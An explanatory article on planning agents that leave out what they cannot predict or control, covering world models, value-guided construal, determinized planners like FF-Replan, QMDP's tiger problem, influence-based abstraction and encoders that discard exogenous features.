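# Agents that plan as if what they cannot handle were absent

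## What does it mean for an agent to leave out what it cannot handle?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal, based on what it observes. Examples include a thermostat, a robot that delivers coffee and a language model that books a holiday. All but the simplest agents have to predict the results of each possible action, and none can do so completely. An agent is part of the world it acts in, so it cannot contain a full copy of that world. It has to plan with a simpler model, which will leave out things that affect how the plan turns out.

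The simplification hypothesis holds that agents tend to omit things they cannot predict or control, and that they do so because these things are difficult to handle, not because they are irrelevant. The hypothesis mainly concerns other people and other AI agents.

### Planners, policies and world models

An agent's planner compares courses of action by predicting their results. It can be part of the agent or a separate program. In *Current Trends in Automated Planning*, Nau (2007) says that a planner may produce a plan, which is a sequence of actions (such as take, move, load, move), or a policy, which is a rule that maps each situation to an action. An agent can also learn a policy by trial and error, in which case it may have no separate planner.

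A world model is whatever an agent uses, explicitly or implicitly, to predict what will follow from its actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on the term and defines it as a compression of how the physical world changes from state to state, built with finite computing resources. Some loss is unavoidable under this definition. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a broad usage, which covers anything that generates future states, such as a video generator, from a narrow one, which requires the model to predict what would happen if the agent took certain actions. An agent needs a model in the narrow sense to plan.

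An agent whose designers never gave it such a model may still have one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved this for agents that can reach a wide range of goals. Their environment has finitely many states, the agent sees all of it, and its probabilities never change. The agent must achieve goals made of up to n sub-goals, each time with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance of success. By offering the agent either-or goals and recording which option it pursues, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The error of the estimate is at most

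√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an agent is optimal (δ = 0) on goals up to 51 sub-goals deep, the error for an event with probability 0.5 is at most 0.1, so the agent cannot have missed the event. For an event with probability 0.02, the limit is 0.028. This is larger than the probability itself, so the theorem allows for an agent that treats the event as impossible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random, although an observer recovers a worse model from the random ones.

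This counts against a crude version of the simplification hypothesis. A highly capable general agent in a stable world cannot overlook much that its goals depend on, however hard it is to handle. The behaviour of less capable agents remains an open question, as does that of any agent in a world whose probabilities shift.

### Why other actors are the main case

An "other actor" is any other person, AI agent or organisation whose choices change the outcome. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem of predicting a world with other actors into two factors. The first is the probability that the others act in a particular way, and the second is the probability of an outcome once everyone has acted. To find the chance of an outcome given its own action, the agent has to multiply these two probabilities for each combination of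 actions the others might take, then add the results. In the board game Diplomacy, where seven players write their orders in secret, the rules completely determine the next board once all the orders are known, so the only uncertainty is about what the other players will order. Even if each of the six opponents had only ten sets of orders to choose from, there would be a million combinations.

Other actors also respond to what an agent does. Rain is an exogenous variable, meaning that it changes independently of the agent's actions. A robot's actions therefore don't make a forecast of rain less accurate, but they may make a forecast of what people will do fail. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes this formally. The standard mathematics of sequential decisions uses fixed transition probabilities P. When people, firms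 and other algorithms adapt to an agent with policy π, the probabilities it faces become P_π, which depend on the policy itself. This is because the others change their behavior, even though physical laws stay the same.

An agent can still be right to ignore other actors' reasoning. In Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, the section *Agent Design Space* allows an agent to treat others as part of nature if they will not change what they do in response to the agent. For example, it can plan around people who block a doorway at random as it would plan around the weather. The chapter *Multiagent Framework* adds that an agent acting strategically should not treat other strategic agents this way.

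### Three kinds of omission

An omission is a part of the environment that affects the outcome but that the agent treats as absent or fixed when it predicts or plans. Omissions arise in three ways, which need different remedies.

The agent may not represent the thing at all. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) lists seven components that a language-model agent's world model needs. One is a model of users, other agents and adversaries, which the paper describes as "implicit and partial" in current systems. This description is an interpretation of the literature, not a measurement.

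An agent may also represent the thing but not use it in its plan. In a simple picture from Upreti and colleagues, the agent keeps a lasting store of knowledge, and at each step it reasons over a working copy that holds only the parts relevant to the moment. A fact can be in the store and never reach the copy. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, measured a similar failure. They tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want and to use this to predict what they will do. On short stories, the language model Llama-3.1-8B identified a character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%, so the model must have been making a systematic mistake. A reminder of the mental state raised the score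 to 63.2%. This is a small model from 2024, the task is answering questions and not planning, and the gap was far smaller on another of the benchmarks. Still, the result establishes that a system can have relevant knowledge and not use it. Language-model agents can neglect a whole world model in the same way. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many tend not to consult one even when it would improve their foresight.

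The third possibility is that the designers left the thing out. For decades, most research on automated planning assumed that nothing in the world changes until the agent acts, which Nau calls the static assumption. Nau judged that this and the other standard assumptions exclude most problems of practical interest. The static assumption persists in work on newer kinds of agents. Ni and colleagues point out that popular test environments for language-model agents, such as the simulated household ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop, contain one decision maker and do not change between its moves. Trivedi and colleagues call the general approach "solipsistic", because it trains and tests systems against targets that never react.

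When designers leave something out, the agent often has no representation of it, so the categories overlap. The distinction still matters because an agent built for an empty world is evidence about its builders, and only weak evidence that agents, left to themselves, drop what is difficult.

### A robot and two corridors

A robot has to cross a building. Corridor A takes 10 seconds and corridor B takes 16. People block corridor A with probability 0.5, and getting past them takes another 20 seconds. Corridor A therefore takes 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 seconds on average, and the robot should use B. A planner that omits people compares 10 with 16 and picks A. On average, its trips take 4 seconds longer than they would through B, and 10 seconds longer than it predicts.

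Now suppose people block A with probability 0.2. A then takes 14 seconds on average, which is still faster than B. The planner that leaves out people forecasts 4 seconds too few for A, but it still correctly picks A, as does a planner that knows the probability.

A prediction error is the gap between what the agent expects and what happens. A decision error is how much worse the agent's choice is than the best one available. In the corridor example, if p is the probability of a blockage, the prediction error is 20p seconds, and the decision error is 20p − 6 seconds when that is positive and zero otherwise.

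| Probability of people in A | True average for A (s) | Error of prediction (s) | Better corridor | Error of decision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14 | 4 | A | 0 |
| 0.3 | 16 | 6 | either | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | B | 4 |
| 0.8 | 26 | 16 | B | 10 |

Conversely, a model can predict well and still lead to a bad decision. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 models of a standard control task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. A model's accuracy across the full range of states showed no clear relation to how well a controller using it performed. They then adjusted one model to make the controller fail while keeping the model's predictions good. The controller's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's measured accuracy rose slightly.

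If the robot can look into A before choosing a corridor, it can take A when the way is clear and B when it is not. When the probability that A is blocked is 0.2, this lowers the average trip from 14 seconds to 11.2. A robot whose planner leaves out people has no reason to look, so an omission that was harmless when the choice was between two fixed options now adds 2.8 seconds to each trip. The probability may also change. Staff who keep meeting the robot in A may start using B, and the robot's own choices will then have made last month's figures wrong.

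All three kinds of omission would send the robot down A. One robot has no concept of people. Another tracks them with a camera and could report the 0.5 correctly, but searches for routes on a floor plan with fixed travel times. A third robot's engineers chose a map format with nowhere to record people. In each case, an observer in the corridor would see the robot waiting behind the same group.

### What would count as evidence

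The behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis. A study supporting it would have to show that the agent omits difficult factors more often than equally relevant easy ones, that it does so even when it has the information about them, and that these omissions make its plans look better than they are.

Two obstacles can cause the same average delay without being equally relevant to a plan. If the people were replaced by a door that shut A half the time, on a timetable, and caused the same 20-second delay, the average delay would not change. But a planner with the timetable could take A when the door was open and B when it was shut, averaging 13 seconds, which is 7 fewer than if it ignored the door. Knowing that there may be people saves only 4 seconds, because the robot cannot foresee when they will be there. An agent that modelled the door and left out the people might therefore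 just be modelling whatever saves the most time. For a fair comparison, the probability of people would have to rise to 0.65, where ignoring them also adds 7 seconds. If agents still modelled the door and left out the people, that would suggest they do so because people are harder to handle.

An experimenter can test for persistence by giving the agent the missing fact and seeing whether its choice changes. The reminder in Saxena and colleagues' experiment works this way, and it removed about half of the errors. Errors that remain after the reminder fit the hypothesis, but those that disappear suggest that the agent left out something it could have handled.

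Plans that look better in prediction than in practice are the easiest sign of an omission to find, but they are also the easiest to misread. Ni and colleagues saw them in Diplomacy, where plans succeeded more often inside a language model's predictions than in the actual game. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option a planner selects will disappoint on average even if its estimates are unbiased. Suppose both corridors really take 16 seconds, and each estimate is independently 4 seconds too high or too low, with equal probability. The planner picks the lower estimate, which averages 14, so it arrives 2 seconds late on average with nothing omitted. Yu and colleagues describe a related effect in learned models, where planning favors the places where the model is too optimistic. One way to distinguish omission from selection is to check forecasts for plans the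 planner did not choose. Selection cannot explain optimism in those forecasts, whereas a planner that omits people underestimates the time for corridor A whether or not it goes that way. The test also assumes that the omitted people would get in the way, because omitting someone who would have held a door open makes a plan look worse than it is.

### Rival explanations

Other explanations predict some of the same behaviour. The agent may lack information, because it never observed the other actors or observed too little to learn their habits. Such an agent should improve as soon as someone tells it about them. Or the agent may have been trained in environments where only it could act. It would then ignore predictable people as readily as unpredictable ones, because its training never rewarded attention to either.

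The last is sensible economy. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that an agent with limited capacity should use it for what its planning will need, and that two models are equally good for a purpose if they lead to the same value calculations. On this account, the robot that ignores people at probability 0.2 makes no mistake if it has no chance to look first. Economy predicts that an agent will leave out what makes little difference to its results, while the simplification hypothesis predicts that it will leave out what is hard to handle, even when doing so makes its results much worse.

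## When is it sound to plan in a simplified world?

A construal is a simplified version of a task that a planner uses to make its plan. A map for cyclists and a map for drivers are two construals of the same town, and each leaves out most of what is there. A good construal leads to a plan that works in the real town while giving the planner little detail to consider.

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, express this as a formula. They treat a task as a collection of causes and effects, such as pulling a coffee table and moving it, or walking into a couch and stopping. A construal c is a subset of these. The planner finds the plan π_c that would be best if only the effects in c existed, and then follows it in the real task, where all of them exist. The value of the construal (its "value of representation", or VOR) is

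VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c),

where U(π_c) is the utility that the plan achieves in the real task and C(c) is the cost of thinking about the detail. Ho and colleagues set C(c) equal to the number of effects in c. They call choosing the construal with the highest value "value-guided construal".

This formula scores a plan by what happens when someone carries it out, not by how good it looked in advance. If someone plans how to move a coffee table but forgets the couch, the plan may seem flawless, but backing into the couch still counts against it.

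In the corridor example, modelling people who block corridor A half the time saves the robot 4 seconds a trip. If planning time counts the same as travelling time, modelling them is worthwhile only if it takes less than 4 seconds. If people are there only a fifth of the time and the robot cannot look first, modelling them saves no time, because the plan stays the same.

### Do people simplify this way?

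Ho and colleagues tested whether people leave out what the formula would leave out. In the first experiment, 161 participants steered a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles in plain view. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale. The researchers split the 84 obstacles by whether the formula would probably include them, and again by whether participants' average awareness of them was high or low. The two splits had a correlation of 0.52.

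People might notice an obstacle just because it is next to their route. A second set of mazes therefore included obstacles that mattered to the plan but were far from the best route, such as one that closes off every path on one side. In one version, 78 participants saw the obstacles while planning but not while moving. They were then shown two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. They remembered the distant but relevant obstacles better than the irrelevant ones. A refined model, which assumes that people revise their construal as they plan, accounted for 87% of the variation between obstacles in how accurately people recalled them, and 53% of the variation in awareness in the first set of mazes. Both figures somewhat overstate how well the model fits, because the researchers tuned its noise settings to each measure.

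Two other groups saw the same mazes without having to plan. One group of 88 looked at them for as long as the planners had, while doing an unrelated task. The other group of 80 followed a trail of markers along a route a planner had taken. The formula still predicted what the planners remembered after the researchers controlled for what these groups remembered. It also did so after they controlled for ten other predictors, including distance from the goal and several measures of which obstacles a person would come across while searching for a route.

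The agreement is not complete, and one of the departures matters for the simplification hypothesis. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues reanalysed two existing sets of maze data and collected a third. They found that people were more aware of an obstacle if it was near others they were attending to. People's reports also came closer to the ideal construal when the relevant obstacles were all on the left or all on the right of the maze than when they were on both sides. A model with an added "spotlight" of attention, which raises awareness of nearby objects, predicted the reports better than the original formula.

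A reviewer objected that participants might simply be tracing a route with their attention, which would spread to nearby obstacles. The researchers accepted that this might happen, but replied that people often represented obstacles far from the route, which tracing alone cannot explain. Either way, what people include depends partly on how easy it is to attend to, not only on how much it matters. The mazes do not show whether people would also drop something important because it was hard to predict, since nothing in them moved and every obstacle was equally easy to understand.

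### When difficult things cost more

The formula that Ho and colleagues tested applies the same penalty to every effect the planner includes. They note that a penalty specific to the planner's algorithm could replace this one. The discussion below of what happens if difficult effects carry a larger penalty is an inference from their formula, not one of their results.

The robot loses 7 seconds if it ignores the door with a timetable, and another 7 if it ignores the people who block corridor A with probability 0.65. Suppose that using the timetable takes 1 second of planning and predicting the people takes 8. A planner that maximises the formula will then model the door and leave out the people. It behaves as the simplification hypothesis predicts because it is rational.

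However, a rational planner of this kind never loses more time by leaving something out than it saves in thinking, which in this case is 8 seconds. If getting past the people took 60 seconds instead of 20, ignoring them would add 33 seconds to the average trip, so the planner would include them. It would also use a forecast of where people will be if getting one took no time. An agent that still ignored people in either case would not be saving time overall.

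This limit holds only if the planner knows how much each omission worsens its plan, and the theory doesn't explain how it could know this. Scoring a construal requires knowing how its plan performs in the real task. A maze with seven obstacles has 2⁷ = 128 possible construals, so scoring them all takes more work than planning once with every obstacle included. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find good construals and use the formula only as a standard for judging them. A robot with no model of people has a harder problem, because it cannot calculate that they delay it by 7 seconds. It would have to learn this from experience or from its designers.

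### Planning as if chance did not exist

Designers often choose the simplified model themselves. In many planning problems, an action can have several possible results. For example, a gripper may drop the block it is lifting, or a truck may arrive in the wrong city. A planner that accounts for every result must choose an action for each state it might reach, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe the problem. Determinization avoids this by converting the problem into one where each action has only one possible result.

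*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes the best-known planner of this kind. The planner determinizes the problem, gives it to a fast conventional planner called FF, and follows the plan until something unexpected happens, then makes a new plan from its current state. The version that entered the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition, in 2004, kept only the most likely result of each action. It won, to general surprise, beating planners that reasoned about the probabilities.

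A later version keeps all of an action's possible outcomes but turns each into a separate action. If lifting a block can succeed or fail, the planner gets two actions, "lift and succeed" and "lift and drop". It can use either, so it plans as if it could choose the outcome. Yoon and colleagues afterwards also ran this version on the 2004 problems. The table gives the number of successes in 30 attempts.

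| Problem | What can go wrong | Most likely result only | All results | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxworld (each of five problems) | A truck reaches the wrong city | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Two routes, one with spare tyres | A flat tyre with no spare ends the attempt | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Exploding blocks | A block destroys something the goal needs | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Tower of Hanoi, two discs at a time | The riskier move can end the attempt | 0 | 11 | 17 |
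| Travel with unreliable completion | Each step usually has to be repeated many times | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In Boxworld, a truck in the wrong city can drive on. The planner misjudges how long the delivery will take, but its next action is usually still good. In the tyre problem, however, a flat tyre without a spare is a dead end, a state from which the goal cannot be reached. Neither simplified version gives the planner a reason to prefer the route with spares, because one leaves out flat tyres and the other lets the planner always choose the outcome in which tyres don't go flat.

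In the travel problem, leaving out the less likely result made the planner too pessimistic. Each step usually has no effect, and the goal can be reached only through the less likely successes. The version that kept only the most likely results therefore found no way to travel at all.

Yoon and colleagues tested FF-Replan on the problems from the 2006 competition, which it had not entered. The version with all results succeeded more often than the official winner on eight of the nine types of problem. Some of these had dead ends, including a driving problem in which the driver could die, where it succeeded 71% of the time and the winner 56%. Yoon and colleagues attribute this mainly to speed. The rivals represented the dangers but often could not handle the size of the problems. A planner that omits something should therefore be compared with the planners that could replace it, not with an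 ideal one.

The 2006 problems were also easier than they appeared. Yoon and colleagues found that many of the tyre problems needed no careful choice of route, and that explosions mattered much less than they had in 2004. They suggested that organisers test problems on a replanner while designing them, to make sure it fails on some. According to Geisser (2019), later competitions responded to the dominance of determinization by using problems in which the probabilities matter. Until then, researchers who looked only at the scores could easily have concluded that chance was unimportant.

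*Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2019) points out that there is no limit to how bad a determinized plan can be. Suppose a shortcut saves one minute but has a 1% chance of causing a delay of L minutes. A planner that keeps only the most likely result takes the shortcut however large L is. On average it loses 0.01L − 1 minutes, which is 9 minutes if L is 1,000 and 999 minutes if L is 100,000.

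Pineda and Zilberstein's remedy is to leave out less. Their planner labels some results of each action as primary and the rest as exceptions. It uses the true probabilities until k exceptions have occurred, then plans as if no more will occur. The 2004 winner corresponds to one primary result per action and k = 0. Setting k = 1 is enough to reveal the danger in the tyre problem, because a single flat on the wrong route ends the attempt. In their experiments, either allowing for exceptions or having more than one primary result could improve performance. They also found that the most likely result is not always the best one to keep, which fits the failure in the travel problem.

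Another approach, hindsight optimization, keeps the fast planner but does not let it pick which random events occur. The computer draws a random sequence of future events, plans as if that sequence were certain, and repeats this many times before choosing an action. Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, report that a planner of this type outperformed FF-Replan on many problems. It is still too optimistic on average, because each plan relies on knowledge of the future that a real agent would not have.

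### Other people as results of one's own actions

Determinization can also remove other actors. Nau explains in *How do you plan if there are other agents* that a planner built for one agent can treat whatever others do as a possible result of that agent's own action. If someone is coming towards you in a hallway and you step to the right, one result is that they step out of your way and another is that they step into it. The planner can give each result a probability, such as 0.9 and 0.1, or just list both as possible.

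If this problem then goes to a planner that turns every possible result into a separate action, the planner can choose what the other person does. It will plan to step right and have the other person make room. It has a full list of what the other person might do, but it ignores the fact that the other person makes the choice. Nau calls a plan "weak" if at least one possible course of events reaches the goal, and "strong" if all of them do. The all-results version of FF-Replan guarantees only a weak plan. When the uncertain results are other people's choices, a weak plan works if everyone happens to cooperate.

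Planning for every possibility soon takes a lot of computation. In Nau's example, a hunter must catch several prey on a grid, and each animal has up to five moves at every step. With six prey, each of the hunter's actions has up to 5⁶ = 15,625 outcomes. A planner that took about 2 seconds for one animal on a 13 × 13 grid needed more than 35 minutes for six animals on a 4 × 4 grid. Nau's group got better results with many prey by having the planner pursue one animal and ignore the others until it caught that one, which leaves at most five outcomes per action.

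The hunter's planner leaves out other actors because there are too many to handle. This is sound because the prey can't leave the grid or hurt the hunter, and the goal has no deadline, so an animal that the planner ignores now will still be there later. The hunter may waste time by walking past one animal while chasing another, but this does no lasting damage. If the prey could escape or bite, the same simplification would be as dangerous as ignoring flat tyres.

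### Uncertainty that disappears after one step

In a partially observable problem, the agent is also unsure about the present. It cannot see the true state of the world, so it acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. Exact planning then takes a great deal of computation, because the planner has to consider every belief the agent might come to hold. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) presents QMDP, an approximation that accounts for the agent's current uncertainty but assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after its next action.

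The method first solves an easier problem in which the agent can always see the state. This gives a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a: the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a in s and acts perfectly from then on. QMDP then weights these numbers by the agent's belief b(s) and picks the action with the highest value of

Σ_s b(s) Q(s, a).

The tiger problem, which Kaelbling (1998) describes in detail, shows what this leaves out. An agent faces two closed doors. Opening one gives a reward of 10, and opening the other, which has a tiger behind it, gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. Whenever the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the problem starts again. For this illustration, a reward counts for 5% less with each step of delay (a discount factor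 of 0.95), and the agent has an extra action: it can wait without penalty, which gives it no information.

If the agent could see the tiger, it would open the correct door at every step and earn 10 each time. With a discount factor of 0.95, these rewards are worth 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200 in total, or 0.95 × 200 = 190 if they start one step later. Each action is therefore worth its immediate reward plus 190.

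| Action | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right | QMDP value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 90 | 200 | 145 |
| Open the right door | 200 | 90 | 145 |
| Listen | 189 | 189 | 189 |
| Wait | 190 | 190 | 190 |

QMDP assumes the agent will know where the tiger is at the next step, so it waits rather than take a penalty of 1 to listen. At the next step the odds are still even, so the calculation gives the same result. The agent waits forever and earns nothing, even though QMDP values its position at 190. Listening until one door has two more tiger reports than the other, then opening the door with fewer reports, earns an average total of about 19.4 after discounting.

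Without the option to wait, QMDP follows this same policy. At even odds it listens, which has a value of 189. After one report, opening the safer door has a value of only 183.5, so it listens again. After two matching reports, that value rises to 196.7 and it opens the door. QMDP listens because that loses the least reward while passing the time, and the useful information is a lucky by-product. Testing only the original problem would not reveal this flaw.

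A planner that accounts for what it won't know later behaves differently. Kaelbling shows that an agent with two moves left should always listen first, even if it is almost sure where the tiger is. If it opened a door, the tiger would move, and the agent would have to make its last move with no idea where the tiger was. QMDP cannot account for this because it assumes the agent will see where the tiger went.

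QMDP is a reasonable choice when information arrives whatever the agent does, as when a robot's camera shows its location as it drives. It fails when the agent has to act specifically to get information. To learn what other people intend, for example, an agent often has to ask them or watch them for a while. A planner that assumes it will soon know their intentions has no reason to do either.

### Keeping the effect and leaving out the cause

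The planner in the corridor example either modelled people or left them out. An option between the two is simpler than modelling them. If people come and go whatever the robot does, the planner needs only the probability that they will be in the way. It can ignore who they are and where they are going.

Influence-based abstraction generalizes this idea. The main example in *About 'Influence'* (Oliehoek, Congeduti and colleagues, 2022) is a waiter, who has to anticipate when the cook will finish a dish but does not have to know how the cook prepares it. Likewise, someone planning a walk across the Dutch mudflats at low tide needs to know when the route will flood, but can ignore how moon, wind and water interact. Both plans still have to account for the outside factor. The tide is an exogenous variable, meaning the walker cannot affect it, but a plan that left it out could be fatal.

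Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, prove that such a simplification can be free of any loss. They divide the world into a local part, which the agent models, and everything else. The local part must contain every variable that directly affects the agent's rewards or observations. Anything outside that acts directly on the local part, such as an action by another agent, is an influence source, written u. The agent needs a forecast I(u | D), which gives the probability of each value of u given D, a record of certain parts of the agent's own history. It can then predict the next local state x′ from the present one x and its action a:

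P(x′ | x, D, a) = Σ_u P(x′ | x, a, u) · I(u | D).

The best plan in this small model does as well as the best plan in the full one. The proof takes the other agents' policies as given, but these can be any rules that determine an agent's next action from what it has seen and done, including learning rules, so the other agents may adapt.

Unlike a simple average, a sound summary uses a record D, which must contain everything in the agent's local history that would improve the forecast. Some of this history matters because the agent has affected the others. If each order slows the cook down, the waiter's forecast must depend on how many orders he has sent in. Other parts matter because they are evidence about the others. In one of Oliehoek and colleagues' examples, two robots search a house for a lost object, and each learns at once if the other finds it. The longer the second robot hears nothing,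 the less likely it is that the first has been in the room with the object. To forecast where the first robot is, the second must therefore remember how long the search has gone on and where the object might be.

The summary must also preserve any dependence between influences. If a busy evening delays both the food and the drinks, separate forecasts for the two will give the wrong probability that both are late. Separate forecasts are enough only if the sources are independent given D.

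Sometimes D is very small. In another example, a rover on Mars can travel more easily once a satellite has worked out a route for it, but the satellite has other work and the rover cannot predict when the route will be ready. Over 20 steps, an on/off variable has 2²⁰ (about a million) possible histories. But a route never disappears once it has arrived, so only 21 histories are possible here: the route arrived at one of the 20 steps, or it has not arrived yet. The rover does not need to track anything else about the satellite.

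The summary is generally hard to obtain because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, and calculating an exact forecast for each is intractable. Influence-based abstraction makes planning easier by moving the difficulty into prediction. This helps most when the agent can reuse a forecast for many plans, or when the others have only a few ways of affecting it. It helps least with people who respond to much of what the agent does, because D then has to include much of the agent's history.

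An approximate forecast may be enough. Oliehoek and colleagues simulated a network of nine junctions and trained models to predict the traffic entering and leaving the central one, using only what was visible there. One model predicted the flows quite accurately. In the rover problem, the rover's results improved as its forecast of the satellite became more accurate. Lambert and colleagues found no such clear relation between accuracy and performance in their pole-balancing experiments. The results probably differ because the rover's model had to predict only the one thing its plan needed.

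Even a poor forecast can be much better than none. When people block corridor A half the time, the robot makes the right choice with any estimate above 0.3, so it can save the 4 seconds without a detailed model of people. If the robot could get a rough estimate with almost no effort, the difficulty of predicting what each person will do does not justify leaving people out.

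## Do trained agents drop what they can neither control nor predict?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. An agent that sees through a camera usually compresses each image first. A neural network called an encoder turns the image into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent vector, and the agent predicts and plans using only that list. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) reduces a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which takes about 150,000 numbers to store, to 192 numbers. If the encoder loses a detail, the agent cannot recover it from that image by planning.

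The encoder learns what to leave out from its training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve. An encoder trained to redraw the image from the latent vector has to keep nearly everything, including distractions, as Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues point out in *Information Prioritization through Empowerment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022). Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict the next latent vector instead of the next image, so they can leave out details such as leaves fluttering in the wind. Other objectives train the encoder to predict the reward or to work out which action the agent took.

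Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, sorts the features of a scene by whether the agent can control them and whether they matter to the task. For the robot that has to choose a corridor, the four cases might look like this:

| | Matters to the task | Does not matter |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can affect it | Its own position | The tracks its wheels leave on the carpet |
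| The robot cannot affect it | People in corridor A | Advertisements on a wall screen |

People in corridor A are the hard case. According to Pendharkar, earlier researchers had studied the other three cases at length but had named this one as a risk without measuring it separately.

### When an uncontrollable variable can go

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when an agent loses nothing by ignoring something it cannot control. They split the state of the world into x, which is exogenous, and e, which is everything else. If the agent takes action a, the next state has to follow the rule

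P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a).

The next value of x then depends only on its present value, while e may depend on x, on itself and on the action. The theorem also requires the reward to be a sum of two parts, r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a), where the action does not appear in the first part. Under these conditions, the best total reward the agent can expect over h steps splits in the same way:

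V(e, x; h) = V_exo(x; h) + V_end(e, x; h).

The proof works backwards from the last step. With one step left, r_exo is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it cannot affect the choice. Each earlier step adds another term that does not depend on the agent's actions. The best policy for the rest of the reward is therefore also best for the full reward, so the agent can ignore r_exo.

Dietterich and colleagues had mobile phone networks in mind. A controller earns more reward when fewer users have slow connections, but the number of slow connections depends heavily on how many customers use the network, which the controller cannot influence.

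This theorem removes only part of the reward. The variable x still appears in r_end and in the rule for e. People in corridor A delay the robot only if it goes that way, so the delay depends on both the people and the action. It therefore belongs in r_end, and the robot still has to account for the people. If the building's managers also penalized the robot whenever it rained, that penalty could be dropped. The variable itself can be dropped only if it affects neither the remaining reward nor anything else that affects that reward.

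Removing the exogenous reward can make learning faster, because the agent needs fewer trials to see the effect of its own actions through the noise. Write B_x for the total exogenous reward in a trial and B_e for the rest. The standard bound on the number of trials needed to evaluate a policy falls exactly when

Var(B_x) > −2 Cov(B_x, B_e).

For example, if B_x has a variance of 9, B_e has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, removing B_x cuts the variance from 10 to 1 and the bound by 90%. But if B_x has a variance of 4, B_e has a variance of 9 and their covariance is −3, the full reward has a variance of 4 + 9 − 6 = 7. Removing B_x raises this to 9, because the exogenous variation had been cancelling some of the variation in B_e.

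Some later theory goes further and assumes that exogenous features are also irrelevant. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) considers a world with d features, each with S possible values. At most k of them are "endogenous", and the others evolve independently of the agent and do not affect the reward. The algorithm is not told which features are which, but the number of trials it needs grows with a power of Sᵏ and only with the logarithm of d. With 20 on/off features of which 3 are endogenous, Sᵏ is 8, while the full world has 2²⁰ states, about a million.

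Their example of an exogenous feature is a flock of birds over a forest trail. A passer-by who blocks the trail would have to count as endogenous, even if the hiker had no influence over them, because they affect how the hike goes. Dropping exogenous features is therefore safe by definition. But a method that chooses which features to keep by checking what the agent can control could drop the passer-by too.

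### Keeping only what the agent can affect

Islam, Tomar and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information*, train an encoder φ on recordings of an agent's behaviour. The network receives the image x_t from one moment and the image x_{t+k} from k steps later, both in compressed form, and has to work out which action a_t the agent took at the first moment. Training raises the average of

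log P(a_t | φ(x_t), φ(x_{t+k})).

A bird in the sky does not help with this, so the encoder need not encode it. The gap between the images matters because a network trained only on consecutive images can succeed in training while encoding too little. In an empty grid, for instance, it can give two squares the same latent vector if they are two or more steps apart, since no single move leads from one to the other.

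The method works well when the rest of the scene is irrelevant. Islam and colleagues showed the agent a grid of nine simulated robots, only one of which followed its commands. Their method beat all the alternatives they tried. On 12 sets of recordings without added distractions, it scored an average of 416, compared with 364 for the best of five alternatives.

In practice, whether this encoder keeps people who cross a robot's route depends on who was driving when the recordings were made. Islam and colleagues point out that the encoder needs to capture whatever influences the recorded actions. Seeing people helps the network infer when the driver braked if the driver braked for them, but if the driver moved at random, it doesn't help and the encoder can drop them. Islam and colleagues call such people "extremely relevant", but their theory assumes that the reward depends only on the action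 and the agent-centred part of the state. It also assumes that the exogenous part of the world doesn't interfere with the agent's own part, so it doesn't cover a person who physically stops the robot.

CF-JEPA explicitly divides the 192 numbers in its representation into a "controllable" part of 128 and an "uncontrollable" part of 64. Training rewards the network for recovering the agent's actions from the first part and penalises it if they can be recovered from the second. The agent plans using only the controllable part, by looking for actions that bring those 128 numbers close to their values for a picture of the goal.

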